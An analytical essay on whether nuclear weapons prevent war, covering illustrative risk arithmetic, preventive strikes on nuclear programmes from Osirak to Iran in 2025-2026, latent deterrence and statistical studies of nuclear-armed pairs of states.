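Suppose two rivals without nuclear weapons have a 1 percent chance each year of a war that kills one million people, and that the chance falls to 0.2 percent if both acquire nuclear weapons. Expected deaths from such a war then fall from 10,000 to 2,000 a year, a gain of 8,000 lives. But if a nuclear war between them would kill 50 million people, a yearly nuclear war risk of 0.016 percent, or one in 6,250, cancels the gain.

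All these numbers are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on how deadly the conventional war would be. The table keeps the same reduction in risk and the same 50 million deaths in a nuclear war.

| Deaths in a conventional war | Expected deaths prevented each year | Nuclear risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80 | 1 in 625,000 a year |
| 1 million | 8,000 | 1 in 6,250 a year |
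| 20 million | 160,000 | About 1 in 310 a year |

Waltz's case is therefore much stronger for great powers that might otherwise fight another world war than for neighbours whose wars kill thousands. In the middle row, the remaining conventional wars alone could cancel the gain. Their probability is 0.2 percent a year, so if 8 percent of them turned nuclear, the annual risk of nuclear war would reach 0.016 percent even without false alarms.

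False alarms could also raise the risk of nuclear war above the break-even point. In the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater examined, four false alarms were serious enough to bring in senior commanders. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a nuclear war, the yearly risk would have been about 0.027 percent, which is above the break-even point in the middle row. However, a war between the superpowers would probably have killed far more people than the example assumes, with or without nuclear weapons.

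The historical record is too short to measure risks this small. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk of nuclear war for an average pair of nuclear-armed states is below 0.016 percent, one would need about 18,700 pair-years without such a war. Today's 36 pairs would take about 520 years to accumulate that many.

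## Preventive attack and states on the threshold of a bomb

Every nuclear state has gone through a period when its rivals could see that it might soon have a bomb and could still try to stop it. During this period, the rivals have a reason to attack the state's nuclear programme, and the state can't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. Anyone who expects new arsenals to bring peace has to explain how their owners get through this period.

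### Attacking now or living with the bomb

A rival has to compare the cost of attacking now with the cost of living beside a nuclear-armed neighbour. Let *L* be what the rival expects to lose if the neighbour gets the bomb, and *s* the share of that loss an attack would prevent. Let *c* be the cost of the fighting, *q* the chance that the neighbour already has a bomb and manages to fire it back, and *D* the damage that bomb would do. The rival gains by attacking if:

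*sL* > *c* + *qD*

The table sets *L* at 100, *c* at 20 and *D* at 5,000. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Stage of the programme | Share of loss prevented (*s*) | Chance of nuclear retaliation (*q*) | Net value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unfinished reactor | 0.6 | 0 | 40 |
| Several plants, some perhaps hidden | 0.3 | 0 | 10 |
| Possibly a first bomb | 0.3 | 1% | −40 |
| A few hidden bombs | 0.2 | 10% | −500 |

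As Waltz would expect, attacking here stops being worthwhile long before the neighbour has a secure second-strike force, because even a 1 percent chance that one bomb survives outweighs the gain. But a government that thinks the bomb threatens its country's existence might put *L* at 1,000. Attacking in the third row would then be worth 230, so the rivals that fear the bomb most have the longest time to attack.

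Doubt about the neighbour's intentions favours waiting. If there is only a 30 percent chance that the neighbour will ever build a bomb, attacking the unfinished reactor is worth −2 to its rival. Waiting until the neighbour's intentions are clear, and attacking at the second stage if necessary, is worth 3 on average. But the rival may discover those intentions too late.

Governments tend to wait before launching a preventive attack, according to *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Levite and Dalton (2026). In 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly drew a red line at uranium enriched to 20 percent. Iran enriched uranium well past that level, but Israel did not attack its nuclear sites until 2025.

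### Are soldiers keener than civilians?

Sagan gives two reasons why he thinks officers favour preventive war more than civilians do. Officers often believe that war will come sooner or later, so they prefer to fight while they are ahead. They also like offensive plans, which let them start a war the way they have rehearsed it. Under President Truman, the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured plans for striking first, and under Eisenhower, senior officers pressed for preventive options, but neither president agreed. Sagan also cites General Krishnaswamy Sundarji, India's army chief during the 1987 crisis, who he believes wanted a chance to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb.

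Waltz had argued in 1981 that few governments would be tempted to launch preventive attacks because they had too little to gain. A strike early in a country's nuclear program is safe, but the country can start again, so the attacker must be ready to strike repeatedly or occupy it. A late strike is worse because the country may already have a bomb. He added that every existing nuclear power had passed through both stages, and that nobody had launched a preventive strike until Israel bombed Iraq in June 1981. He overlooked an Iranian air raid on the same Iraqi reactor nine months earlier, and the Allied attacks on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway during the Second World War.

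The attacks since 1981 don't fit Sagan's account well, because elected civilians ordered them. *How Trump Made the World Go Nuclear* (Day 2026) reports that before the 2026 war with Iran, America's top general, Dan Caine, warned that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, and President Trump dismissed the warning. But Sagan worries most about countries where civilians don't firmly control the army, so Israel and the United States are poor tests of his account.

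### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said Iraq would otherwise have made several bombs of the kind dropped on Hiroshima. Specialists still dispute this, since the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material and Iraq would have had to hide the work from French technicians and international inspectors. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper on a US Defense Department website, notes that a successful preventive attack may destroy the evidence that there was a threat.

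Iraq then set up a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. The raid on Osirak had closed one route to a bomb but apparently made Saddam Hussein more determined to find another. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, he ordered a rush to finish one bomb by April 1991, as the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2024) recounts in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. The effort ended only when an American-led coalition defeated Iraq in the war over Kuwait in February 1991.

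In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert, that international inspectors later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Israeli officials were confident that the site was Syria's whole bomb-related programme. Israel kept quiet about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria to deny having a reactor and not retaliate. There is no public evidence that Syria tried again. Defenders of the raid often point out that Islamic State fighters overran the area in 2014.

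Scott Silverstone (2019), in *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War*, argues that most preventive attackers create the greater danger they wanted to avoid, because their attacks leave behind hostility and a desire for revenge. Iraq fits this pattern, but Syria does not. This may be largely because Iraq still had trained scientists and plenty of money after the attack, while Syria had relied on North Korean help for its one reactor.

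### The attacks that never came

Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb might be the worst event of the 1960s, and in 1963 his envoy sounded out Khrushchev about joint action against China, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation, and China tested one the next month. Less than eight years later, President Nixon visited Beijing. Kennedy had greatly overestimated *L*, as frightened governments may often do.

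In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb Yongbyon, where North Korea made plutonium. The Pentagon expected the resulting war to kill enormous numbers of people, since Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production. The agreement broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Diplomacy delayed the bomb by some years. An attack might also have delayed it, but with a much greater loss of life.

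### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined the attack on 22 June. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all but one of the enrichment plants Iran had declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has never let inspectors into the remaining plant, at Isfahan. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

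A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought new attacks on nuclear facilities, as Hürriyet Daily News reports in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Day, who opposes the war, writes that by October it had killed at least 18 American service members and wounded more than 800, and that Trump had expected it to last days or weeks. That expectation matters to the calculation above because an attacker that underestimates *c* will attack too readily.

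Nobody outside Iran can say how much of its nuclear programme is left. The IAEA last estimated Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms, as of the day the 2025 bombing began, and cannot establish its present size or location (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). In the quarter before the agency's November 2026 board meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran kept them out of the bombed sites, giving security concerns as one reason (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026). At the meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

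The attackers destroyed most of the known equipment but lost track of the uranium enriched to 60 percent. How much that matters depends on how much work it takes to turn this uranium into a bomb.

### How a civilian programme creates the option of a bomb

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. The same machines can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

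The table follows 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and assumes that the plant loses none of the seven. The last column uses the industry's standard formula for enrichment work and assumes that the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235.

| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Atoms left | Work done towards 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 1,000 | 0% |
| 4% | Power stations | 175 | 62% |
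| 20% | Some research reactors | 35 | 89% |
| 60% | Iran's stockpile in 2025 | 12 | 97% |
| 90% | Bombs | 8 | 100% |

A country that makes its own reactor fuel has done more than half the enrichment work for a bomb, although fueling a power station requires processing far more uranium than making a weapon does. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the stockpile could supply about ten with a little more enrichment, which a small hidden plant could do.

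A state can also make a bomb from plutonium, which forms in the fuel of ordinary reactors. A reprocessing plant can separate the plutonium for use in new fuel or bombs. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb.

Building such plants takes much longer than using them. Fuhrmann reports that eighteen countries have tried to develop centrifuges and only seven succeeded. Those seven took an average of fifteen years to reach large-scale production, and Iran took twenty-one. A state that already has a working plant could be decades ahead of one that starts from nothing.

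Levite and Dalton call a country a threshold state if it could make at least one nuclear explosive within roughly three to six months of deciding to. They distinguish this from latency, in which a country acquires useful technology without meaning to create a weapons option, and from hedging, in which it deliberately keeps a slower option open. Besides uranium or plutonium, a threshold state needs the knowledge to design a warhead, a way to deliver it, armed forces able to handle it, and a plan for using its position politically. In 2024 a former head of Iran's atomic agency compared the country's nuclear programme to a car, saying Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, each for its own purpose.

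A country can reach the threshold of a bomb without clearly breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which non-nuclear states promise not to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty doesn't define "manufacture", and it lets members leave at three months' notice. Many governments joined partly because they could leave. The IAEA checks nuclear material but has no routine authority to look for warhead designs or missiles. Its inspectors may even help a threshold state by certifying how much material it has.

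### Can the option alone deter?

Jonathan Schell, an American writer and campaigner against nuclear weapons, proposed in his 1984 book *The Abolition* that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. He argued that leaders would still see that aggression led to annihilation, though after a few more steps. Dismantling the warheads would also remove the risk of an accidental launch. In the 1990s Michael Mazarr developed the idea under the name "virtual nuclear arsenals".

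According to Fuhrmann's summary, Waltz thought such a world would be unstable. In a crisis, each state would hurry to rearm for fear that a rival would do so first and exploit its brief monopoly. This is much like Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, except that governments would first have to race to build their warheads. The factories would also be obvious targets. Schell's plan therefore needs laboratories and plants that can survive bombing and still produce weapons, something like a second-strike force.

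Fuhrmann asks instead whether having the option to build a bomb helps a country today, when nine states already have one. He describes three ways it might.

- In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build a bomb if a rival attacks. One Japanese defence official said that if a North Korean missile hit Japan, the process of building nuclear weapons would begin.
- In deterrence by delayed attack, the state would also use the bomb once it was ready, perhaps months into a war.
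- In deterrence by doubt, rivals fear that it may already have one. American commanders had this worry about Iraq in 1991.

The punishment in all of these threats comes late, so an attacker may hope to win the war or destroy the plants first. Building and using a bomb would also harm the defender, and the programme may provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent. Fuhrmann therefore expects these threats to work only when a state can make its own bomb material and has a great deal at stake. He thinks it also helps if the state convinces others that it won't build a bomb unless attacked.

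To test this, he and his colleagues identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. One test, which he described in a 2024 talk, *Influence Without Arms*, covered pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010. It compared the change in their United Nations votes after one of them gained the technology with the change in similar pairs where neither did. When the new owner showed restraint, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 percent more alike over at least the next six years. When it was racing to build a bomb, they became 10 to 32 percent less alike. Restrained owners also had fewer international crises, while unrestrained ones faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

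UN votes are only loosely related to decisions about war, so the finding on crises is better evidence of deterrence. Restrained states such as Japan and Germany also tend to be rich, fairly secure and allied to the United States, which makes the effect of restraint harder to isolate. Comparing each pair of states with similar pairs reduces this problem, but a state may show restraint because it already expects less trouble. The results support a modest claim that restraint matters a good deal, and Fuhrmann expects the benefits to be small and unreliable.

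### Iran, Japan and North Korea

Israel and the United States have attacked Iran twice, even though a former Iranian president, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, had said that doing so would be "foolhardy" once the country had mastered the production of nuclear fuel. They bombed even Fordow, an enrichment plant deep under a mountain, although Fuhrmann had expected buried and scattered plants to make attacks less attractive.

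| | Iran in 2025 | Japan | North Korea before 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to make bomb material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals expected it to stop short | Israel did not | Mostly | No |
| Other protection | Missiles and weakened allies | Alliance with the United States | Artillery near Seoul |
| What happened | Two wars | No attack | No attack, then a bomb |

In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) kept the same conditions for latent deterrence after the attacks. He still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan well placed, because all three can make bomb material and hardly anyone believes they are racing to build a weapon. On this view, Iran failed to deter attack because it didn't reassure its enemies. It was the only non-nuclear state enriching uranium to 60 percent, and it had no plausible civilian need for uranium at that level.

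That explanation is reasonable, but it comes close to being true by definition if every state that gets attacked counts as unrestrained. American intelligence agencies said publicly in March 2025 that they did not believe Iran was building a bomb. Levite and Dalton write that Israel apparently concluded Iran was moving beyond the threshold. If restraint protects a state only when its most suspicious enemy believes the state is restrained, a state with bitter enemies can't count on that protection. Levite and Dalton also write that a threshold state may use its position to shield lower-level aggression, much as Kapur thinks Pakistan does with its bombs. Iran armed groups that fought Israel, which made it even harder for Iran to reassure Israel.

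Japan keeps more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, and former defence ministers have called its nuclear technology a deterrent. Japan has avoided attack, but any country considering one must also consider how the United States would respond, so we can learn little from Japan's safety about how much the plutonium deters.

North Korea also believed for a time that the ability to build a bomb could deter attack. In 2004 its officials showed visiting Americans a jar of plutonium and told them they had now seen the country's deterrent. In 1994, however, artillery had probably protected the country more than its plutonium had. Its leaders went on to build weapons, presumably because, as Levite and Dalton suggest, stopping at the threshold seemed nearly as damaging and risky as crossing it.

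Israel held back for more than a decade while Iran's nuclear programme grew, and attacked it only after badly weakening Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaging Iranian air defences in 2024. If fear of an Iranian bomb had been the main restraint, Israel should have grown more cautious as Iran came closer to one. Iran's missiles and allies better explain the delay. The attacks are therefore strong evidence against relying only on the ability to build a bomb when a stronger enemy can reach the nuclear plants. They don't test Schell's proposal, because both attackers, Israel and the United States, already had nuclear weapons.

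### Did the attacks make other states want the bomb?

Rosemary Kelanic, a Middle East expert, told Day that the lesson for countries that are not America's friends was to "get a nuclear weapon". *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, published by INSS, a research institute in Tel Aviv, reports a similar view from Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader. In October 2025 he said that if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defence minister, he would support building a bomb. His remark shows regret in one part of the Iranian leadership, but not a decision to build.

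Interest in nuclear weapons has also grown among America's allies. Poland's president wants a security strategy "based on nuclear potential", many South Korean politicians want the technology to build a bomb quickly, and Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law in June 2026. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, may open a debate on the country's rules against having, making or hosting nuclear weapons (Kuramitsu 2026, *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles*). Levite and Dalton attribute the allies' interest mainly to fear that Washington will stop protecting them, so this is weak evidence about the effect of bombing Iran. Changing a law or opening a debate falls far short of starting a weapons programme, and there is no public evidence that any of these four countries has started one.

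The attacks could persuade some governments that only a finished bomb would keep them safe, and others that approaching one is too dangerous. It is too early to tell, since a new programme would probably be secret and take years to show results. The full extent of Iraq's larger effort after the 1981 Osirak raid became known only when inspectors arrived in 1991.

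## What statistics show about nuclear weapons and war

No single crisis can show what would have happened without nuclear weapons. Political scientists have therefore compared thousands of pairs of states over many decades to see whether nuclear-armed states fight more or less often than other states.

### Pairs of states, year by year

In these studies, each row of data describes one pair of states in one year, such as Greece and Turkey in 1974. The row records whether both, one or neither had nuclear weapons, and whether the two had a militarised dispute or a war, usually defined as at least 1,000 battle deaths. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, built a dataset of this kind for 167 countries from 1954 to 2010. They scored the level of conflict in each row from 0, for no dispute, to 7, for a war with heavy losses on both sides.

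| Nuclear states in the pair | Pairs | Rows (pair-years) | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

There are 44 nuclear pairs here, not today's 36, presumably because South Africa counts for the years when it had bombs.

These raw averages make nuclear pairs look 25 times as prone to conflict as non-nuclear ones, but the two groups differ in more than their weapons. Most non-nuclear pairs, like Tanzania and Turkey, have little to fight about and no easy way to fight. Nuclear states tend to be great powers or to have bitter enemies. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, found that nuclear states took part in 19.8 percent of the world's wars after 1946, although they made up less than 4 percent of its states. Two states drawn at random would include a nuclear one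 only about 7 percent of the time.

Researchers try to make the comparison fairer with a regression, which estimates the effect of nuclear weapons while holding other differences constant, such as distance, military strength and alliances. If *p* is a pair's chance of war in a given year, the usual model is:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × (one has the bomb) + *b*₂ × (both have it) + other factors

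The odds of war are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If *b*₂ is −0.7, the odds for a nuclear pair are about half those for a similar pair without nuclear weapons.

### Rauchhaus and the 2.7 million

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, applied a model of this kind to pairs of states from the whole international system, using a version that accounts for the similarity between one year of a rivalry and the next. The odds of war were much lower when both states had nuclear weapons, but disputes and wars were both more likely when only one did. He also found more risk-taking in low-level disputes between nuclear states, and interpreted the results together as support for the stability-instability paradox.

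According to Steward, Rauchhaus estimated that non-nuclear pairs of states were about 2.7 million times as likely to go to war as nuclear pairs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 893,000 to 8,531,000. If a non-nuclear pair has a one-in-10,000 chance of war each year, the central estimate implies that a nuclear pair would fight once every 27 billion years on average, and that today's 36 nuclear pairs together would have one war every 750 million years. But India and Pakistan fought at Kargil within about a decade of Pakistan's first usable bomb.

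Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reran the analysis and reported in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing* (2013) that a computational error had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million.

### How zero wars can produce a number in the millions

Steward explains that the fault arises when a model is used to estimate the chance of something that never happens in one of the groups. Statisticians call this separation. The table uses Bailo and Goldsmith's 1,115 nuclear pair-years as an example, on the assumption that they contain no wars and that each year is independent.

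| Assumed chance of war per nuclear pair per year | Chance of seeing no war in 1,115 pair-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% |

A regression picks the values that make the observed data most likely. Here a smaller risk always fits slightly better, so the best estimate is a risk of exactly zero, which means a *b*₂ of minus infinity. The computer stops at a finite number once further steps hardly improve the fit, in this case −14.8, which corresponds to a factor of 2.7 million. The data rule out a risk of one in 100, but they barely distinguish one in 100,000 from one in a billion.

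An almost arbitrary estimate can still look precise. Researchers using models like Rauchhaus's usually calculate the margin of error from how far the outcomes differ from the predictions. If the model predicts practically no wars and none occur, the two barely differ, so the margin of error is small.

Rauchhaus can't have counted Kargil as a war, because the data contained no war between two nuclear states. Yet the Correlates of War project puts the deaths there at about 1,200, above the usual threshold of 1,000, and Bailo and Goldsmith cite a second database that also puts them above 1,000. If the true figure were a fifth lower, Kargil would count only as a dispute. Counting it as a war raises the raw rate for nuclear pairs from zero to one in 1,115 pair-years, about nine times the one in 10,000 assumed above for non-nuclear pairs.

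Bell and Miller used the statistician David Firth's correction, which keeps estimates finite. In the simplest comparison of two groups, it is equivalent to adding half a war and half a peaceful year to each group. Zero wars in 1,115 pair-years then gives an estimated risk of about one in 2,200 a year.

### What remained after the correction

*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller 2015) gives the full results. The table lists them beside the 2009 findings.

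| Type of pair and conflict | 2009 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Both armed, war | Far less likely | No significant difference |
| Both armed, low-level conflict | More risk-taking | No significant difference |
| One armed, war | More likely | No more likely |
| One armed, low-level conflict | More likely | More likely |

Each comparison is with pairs in which neither state has nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller thought the last result arose because states widen their interests after they get the bomb. They did not find that weaker states used the bomb as a shield to attack stronger non-nuclear states.

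A finding of "no significant difference" leaves open whether nuclear weapons prevent war. Suppose each of the 44 nuclear pairs would have had a one-in-1,000 chance of war each year without the bomb, and that the bomb cut that chance by 90%. Over 1,115 pair-years, one would expect 1.1 wars without the effect and 0.1 with it. The real number is zero or one, depending on whether Kargil is counted, and either could easily occur in both cases. The data therefore can't distinguish an effect large enough to vindicate Waltz from no effect at all. Bell and Miller's correction removes what had looked like overwhelming evidence for nuclear peace, but it doesn't provide evidence against it.

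Disputes are much more common than wars, so there is more evidence on low-level conflict, but a few rivalries dominate it. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data, 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict. Five pairs account for about 85 percent of the total conflict score among nuclear states. India and Pakistan alone account for more than a quarter, from only 21 of the 1,115 pair-years. An average for nuclear pairs therefore mostly reflects conflict between India and Pakistan and among the United States, Russia and China.

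### Does the bomb embolden its owner?

Two states that quarrel often may do so both before and after one of them gets nuclear weapons. For example, one pair might have a dispute in 10 percent of years in both periods, while thousands of peaceful pairs without nuclear weapons have one in 0.1 percent of years. A regression that pools all pairs and years will show disputes to be about a hundred times as common when one state has nuclear weapons. Comparing the first pair's disputes before and after will show no effect. Control variables reduce the difference between the two estimates, but they can't capture everything that makes two states enemies.

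Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, showed that Bell and Miller's finding that nuclear states start more disputes depended heavily on including all pairs of states and pooling the observations. When Suh accounted for differences between pairs in other ways, the emboldening effect was no longer robust, but nuclear states were consistently less likely to be the target of a dispute. Suh (2022), in the plain-language summary *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, suggests that threats of nuclear escalation are more believable when a state is defending its territory than when it is seizing someone else's.

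Suh's finding supports the optimists' view that nuclear weapons protect their owner, and it weakens the claim that they generally make the owner more aggressive. But this is an average, and there may be a few dangerous exceptions. Suh allows that the bomb may embolden some states, and mentions a strong claim to lost territory as one condition that could make an attacker's nuclear threats credible. Pakistan's claim to Kashmir fits that description.

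In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) reached a compatible result using different data, on all international crises from 1945 to 2000. Opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to use violence, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. States still working on a bomb had more crises.

The effect of nuclear weapons may also depend on how long a state has had them. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, studied how states respond to militarised challenges. New nuclear states were more likely to answer a challenge in kind, and their own challenges were more likely to meet resistance. Over time both effects reversed. This fits Waltz's preference for a slow spread, since nuclear states seem to learn from experience, but it also implies that each new one brings a period of danger. The evidence is thin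 because few states have ever acquired nuclear weapons, and those that have had them longest are mostly great powers whose relations also changed for other reasons.

In the doctoral dissertation *Nuclear Strategy and Traumatic Events*, Goulart (2023) agrees with Rauchhaus that nuclear pairs have more militarised disputes on average. Goulart also examines how states behave after a shock such as heavy sanctions, a loss of territory or the end of an alliance. Most of these shocks made new disputes less likely between non-nuclear states but more likely between nuclear ones. Goulart's explanation is that people take more risks after a loss, and that willingness to take risks matters more in a nuclear rivalry. This result is hard to reconcile with the expectation that nuclear states are most careful under pressure.

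The standard data also leave out much of the indirect conflict between nuclear rivals. In the 1980s, for example, the United States armed Afghan fighters against Soviet troops, but a list of disputes would show no armed clash between the two superpowers. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan 2026) added a measure of indirect conflict and found that nuclear pairs are significantly more likely to engage in it. Atwell and Logan argue that earlier studies disagreed because they overlooked these wars. If they are right, nuclear rivals shift some of their violence to other countries, and data on direct clashes make them look more peaceful than they are. But great powers with global interests would probably back opposing sides in some civil wars even without nuclear weapons, which makes it harder to show that the weapons cause the indirect conflict.

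### States arm because they expect trouble

Hostility can lead states both to acquire nuclear weapons and to get into disputes, which makes the weapons' own effect hard to isolate. This problem also affects Kroenig and Trager's comparison of nuclear pairs with one another. In *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, Gartzke and Jo (2009) tried to correct for it with an instrument, a factor that affects a state's disputes only by affecting whether it gets the bomb. If disputes rise and fall with the instrument, the bomb is the likely reason. After this correction, nuclear weapons raised a state's diplomatic standing but hardly changed whether it fought.

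Other researchers reran the analysis of diplomatic standing in 2020 and got an identical coefficient, according to FORRT's *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, an entry in a database of replications. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't test whether the instrument was valid. Validity is hard to establish because most things that help a country build a bomb, such as industry and scientists, also help it fight.

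The answer also depends on whether one compares a new nuclear state with its own last years without the bomb or with states that never tried to build one. Research published by the Rising Powers Initiative found that a state's risk of being attacked grows as it gets closer to a bomb, especially in disputes over territory. The risk drops sharply once the state has a bomb, but not below that of states that never tried.

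### Building a non-nuclear India and Pakistan

Bailo and Goldsmith used a method called synthetic control to avoid comparing India and Pakistan with a pair as different as Botswana and Costa Rica. The method combines several pairs of countries into an artificial pair whose record closely matches that of the nuclear pair before it acquired nuclear weapons. They then used the artificial pair's later record to estimate what would have happened without those weapons.

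| Real pair | Year both had the bomb | Main ingredients of the artificial pair | Conflict afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Egypt–Israel 57%, Greece–Turkey 32% | Well above the artificial pair |
| China and India | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica 53%, Greece–Turkey 35% | About the same |
| North Korea and the United States | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia 35%, Greece–Turkey 29% | Somewhat lower |

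Of the three rivalries, only the one between India and Pakistan fit the stability-instability paradox by becoming more violent. Using Powell's work on resolve, Bailo and Goldsmith expected more fighting where the weaker state cares more about the dispute. They therefore expected an increase for North Korea as well as Pakistan, but did not find one for North Korea. They expected no increase between China and India, since neither cared enough about the border, and they found none. They concluded that support for the paradox is weak, and that scholars have relied on India and Pakistan because the case seems to fit.

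The positive result also has weaknesses. Egypt and Israel, which make up more than half of the artificial India–Pakistan pair, signed a peace treaty in 1979, so that part of the pair was likely to stay quiet after 1990 whatever effect nuclear weapons have. The insurgency in Kashmir, which followed a disputed local election in 1987, also broke out at almost the same time as Pakistan got the bomb. In addition, the conflict score measures the frequency of conflict better than its deadliness. It treats all wars with more than 1,000 deaths alike and averages over five years, so it was higher around 1999 than around 1971, when far more soldiers died. The jump after 1990 therefore means that India and Pakistan clashed more often, which is compatible with Ganguly's view that nuclear weapons kept the clashes small.

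The negative results are no more reliable. The statistical test for North Korea has only four years of data after 2006. All the data end in 2010, so they exclude the 2020 clash in the Himalayas in which Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other.

### Other reasons for peace since 1945

Statistical models can separate nuclear weapons from other causes only if the two vary independently, and after 1945 many things changed at once. In 1988 the political scientist John Mueller argued that the bomb had not been needed to prevent a third world war. Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, lists four other causes:

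- Leaders remembered a war that had killed some 50 million people.
- The two states able to start another, the United States and the Soviet Union, had won the last one and were largely content with what they held.
- Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest.
- Both sides believed that a small war between them could easily grow into a ruinous one, with or without nuclear weapons.

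He compared nuclear and conventional world war to jumping from the 50th floor and the 5th. The higher jump is more frightening, but anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will do neither.

Mueller thought American industry could have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe by itself. The Soviet Union might have overrun the continent, but it couldn't have stopped the United States from mobilising and wearing it down, as it had worn down Germany and Japan. Stalin knew what American factories could do, because the United States had sent his armies 409,526 trucks and more than 12,000 combat vehicles.

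Japan is a problem for this argument because its leaders also knew about American industry and still attacked in 1941. As Waltz argued, conventional war leaves room for such gambles in a way that nuclear war does not. Mueller would reply that Japan wanted an empire and the Soviet Union already had one. He also conceded that nuclear weapons could help if a reckless leader like Hitler took over a major power, and called them "extra insurance against unlikely calamity". Because a third world war would be so destructive, such insurance could still be very valuable if the risk of nuclear war is low enough.

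Mueller also thought that war among developed countries was dying out, just as slavery and duelling had. Nuclear-armed Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, counts against that. But the peace among other countries without nuclear weapons, such as Sweden, Brazil and New Zealand, shows that nuclear deterrence can't be the only thing keeping states from war.

### Is the long peace longer than chance would allow?

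Some statisticians doubt the assumption behind all these explanations, that the peace among great powers since 1945 needs explaining. War deaths have a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that a few enormous wars account for most of the total, so long quiet periods occur even when the underlying risk of war has not changed. Two world wars began between 1823 and 1945, or about one every 61 years. If wars of that size began at random at that constant rate, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without one would be roughly 27 percent.

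The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this more carefully in 2018, using the sizes and dates of interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. He simulated a world in which the underlying risk never changed, and found that periods like the violence of 1914 to 1945 and the calm that followed were fairly common in the simulations. He estimated that the calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied two thousand years of conflicts and found no trend in the time between very large ones. They also showed that the average death toll of past wars underestimates the toll to expect from future ones, because the record probably doesn't include the worst possible war.

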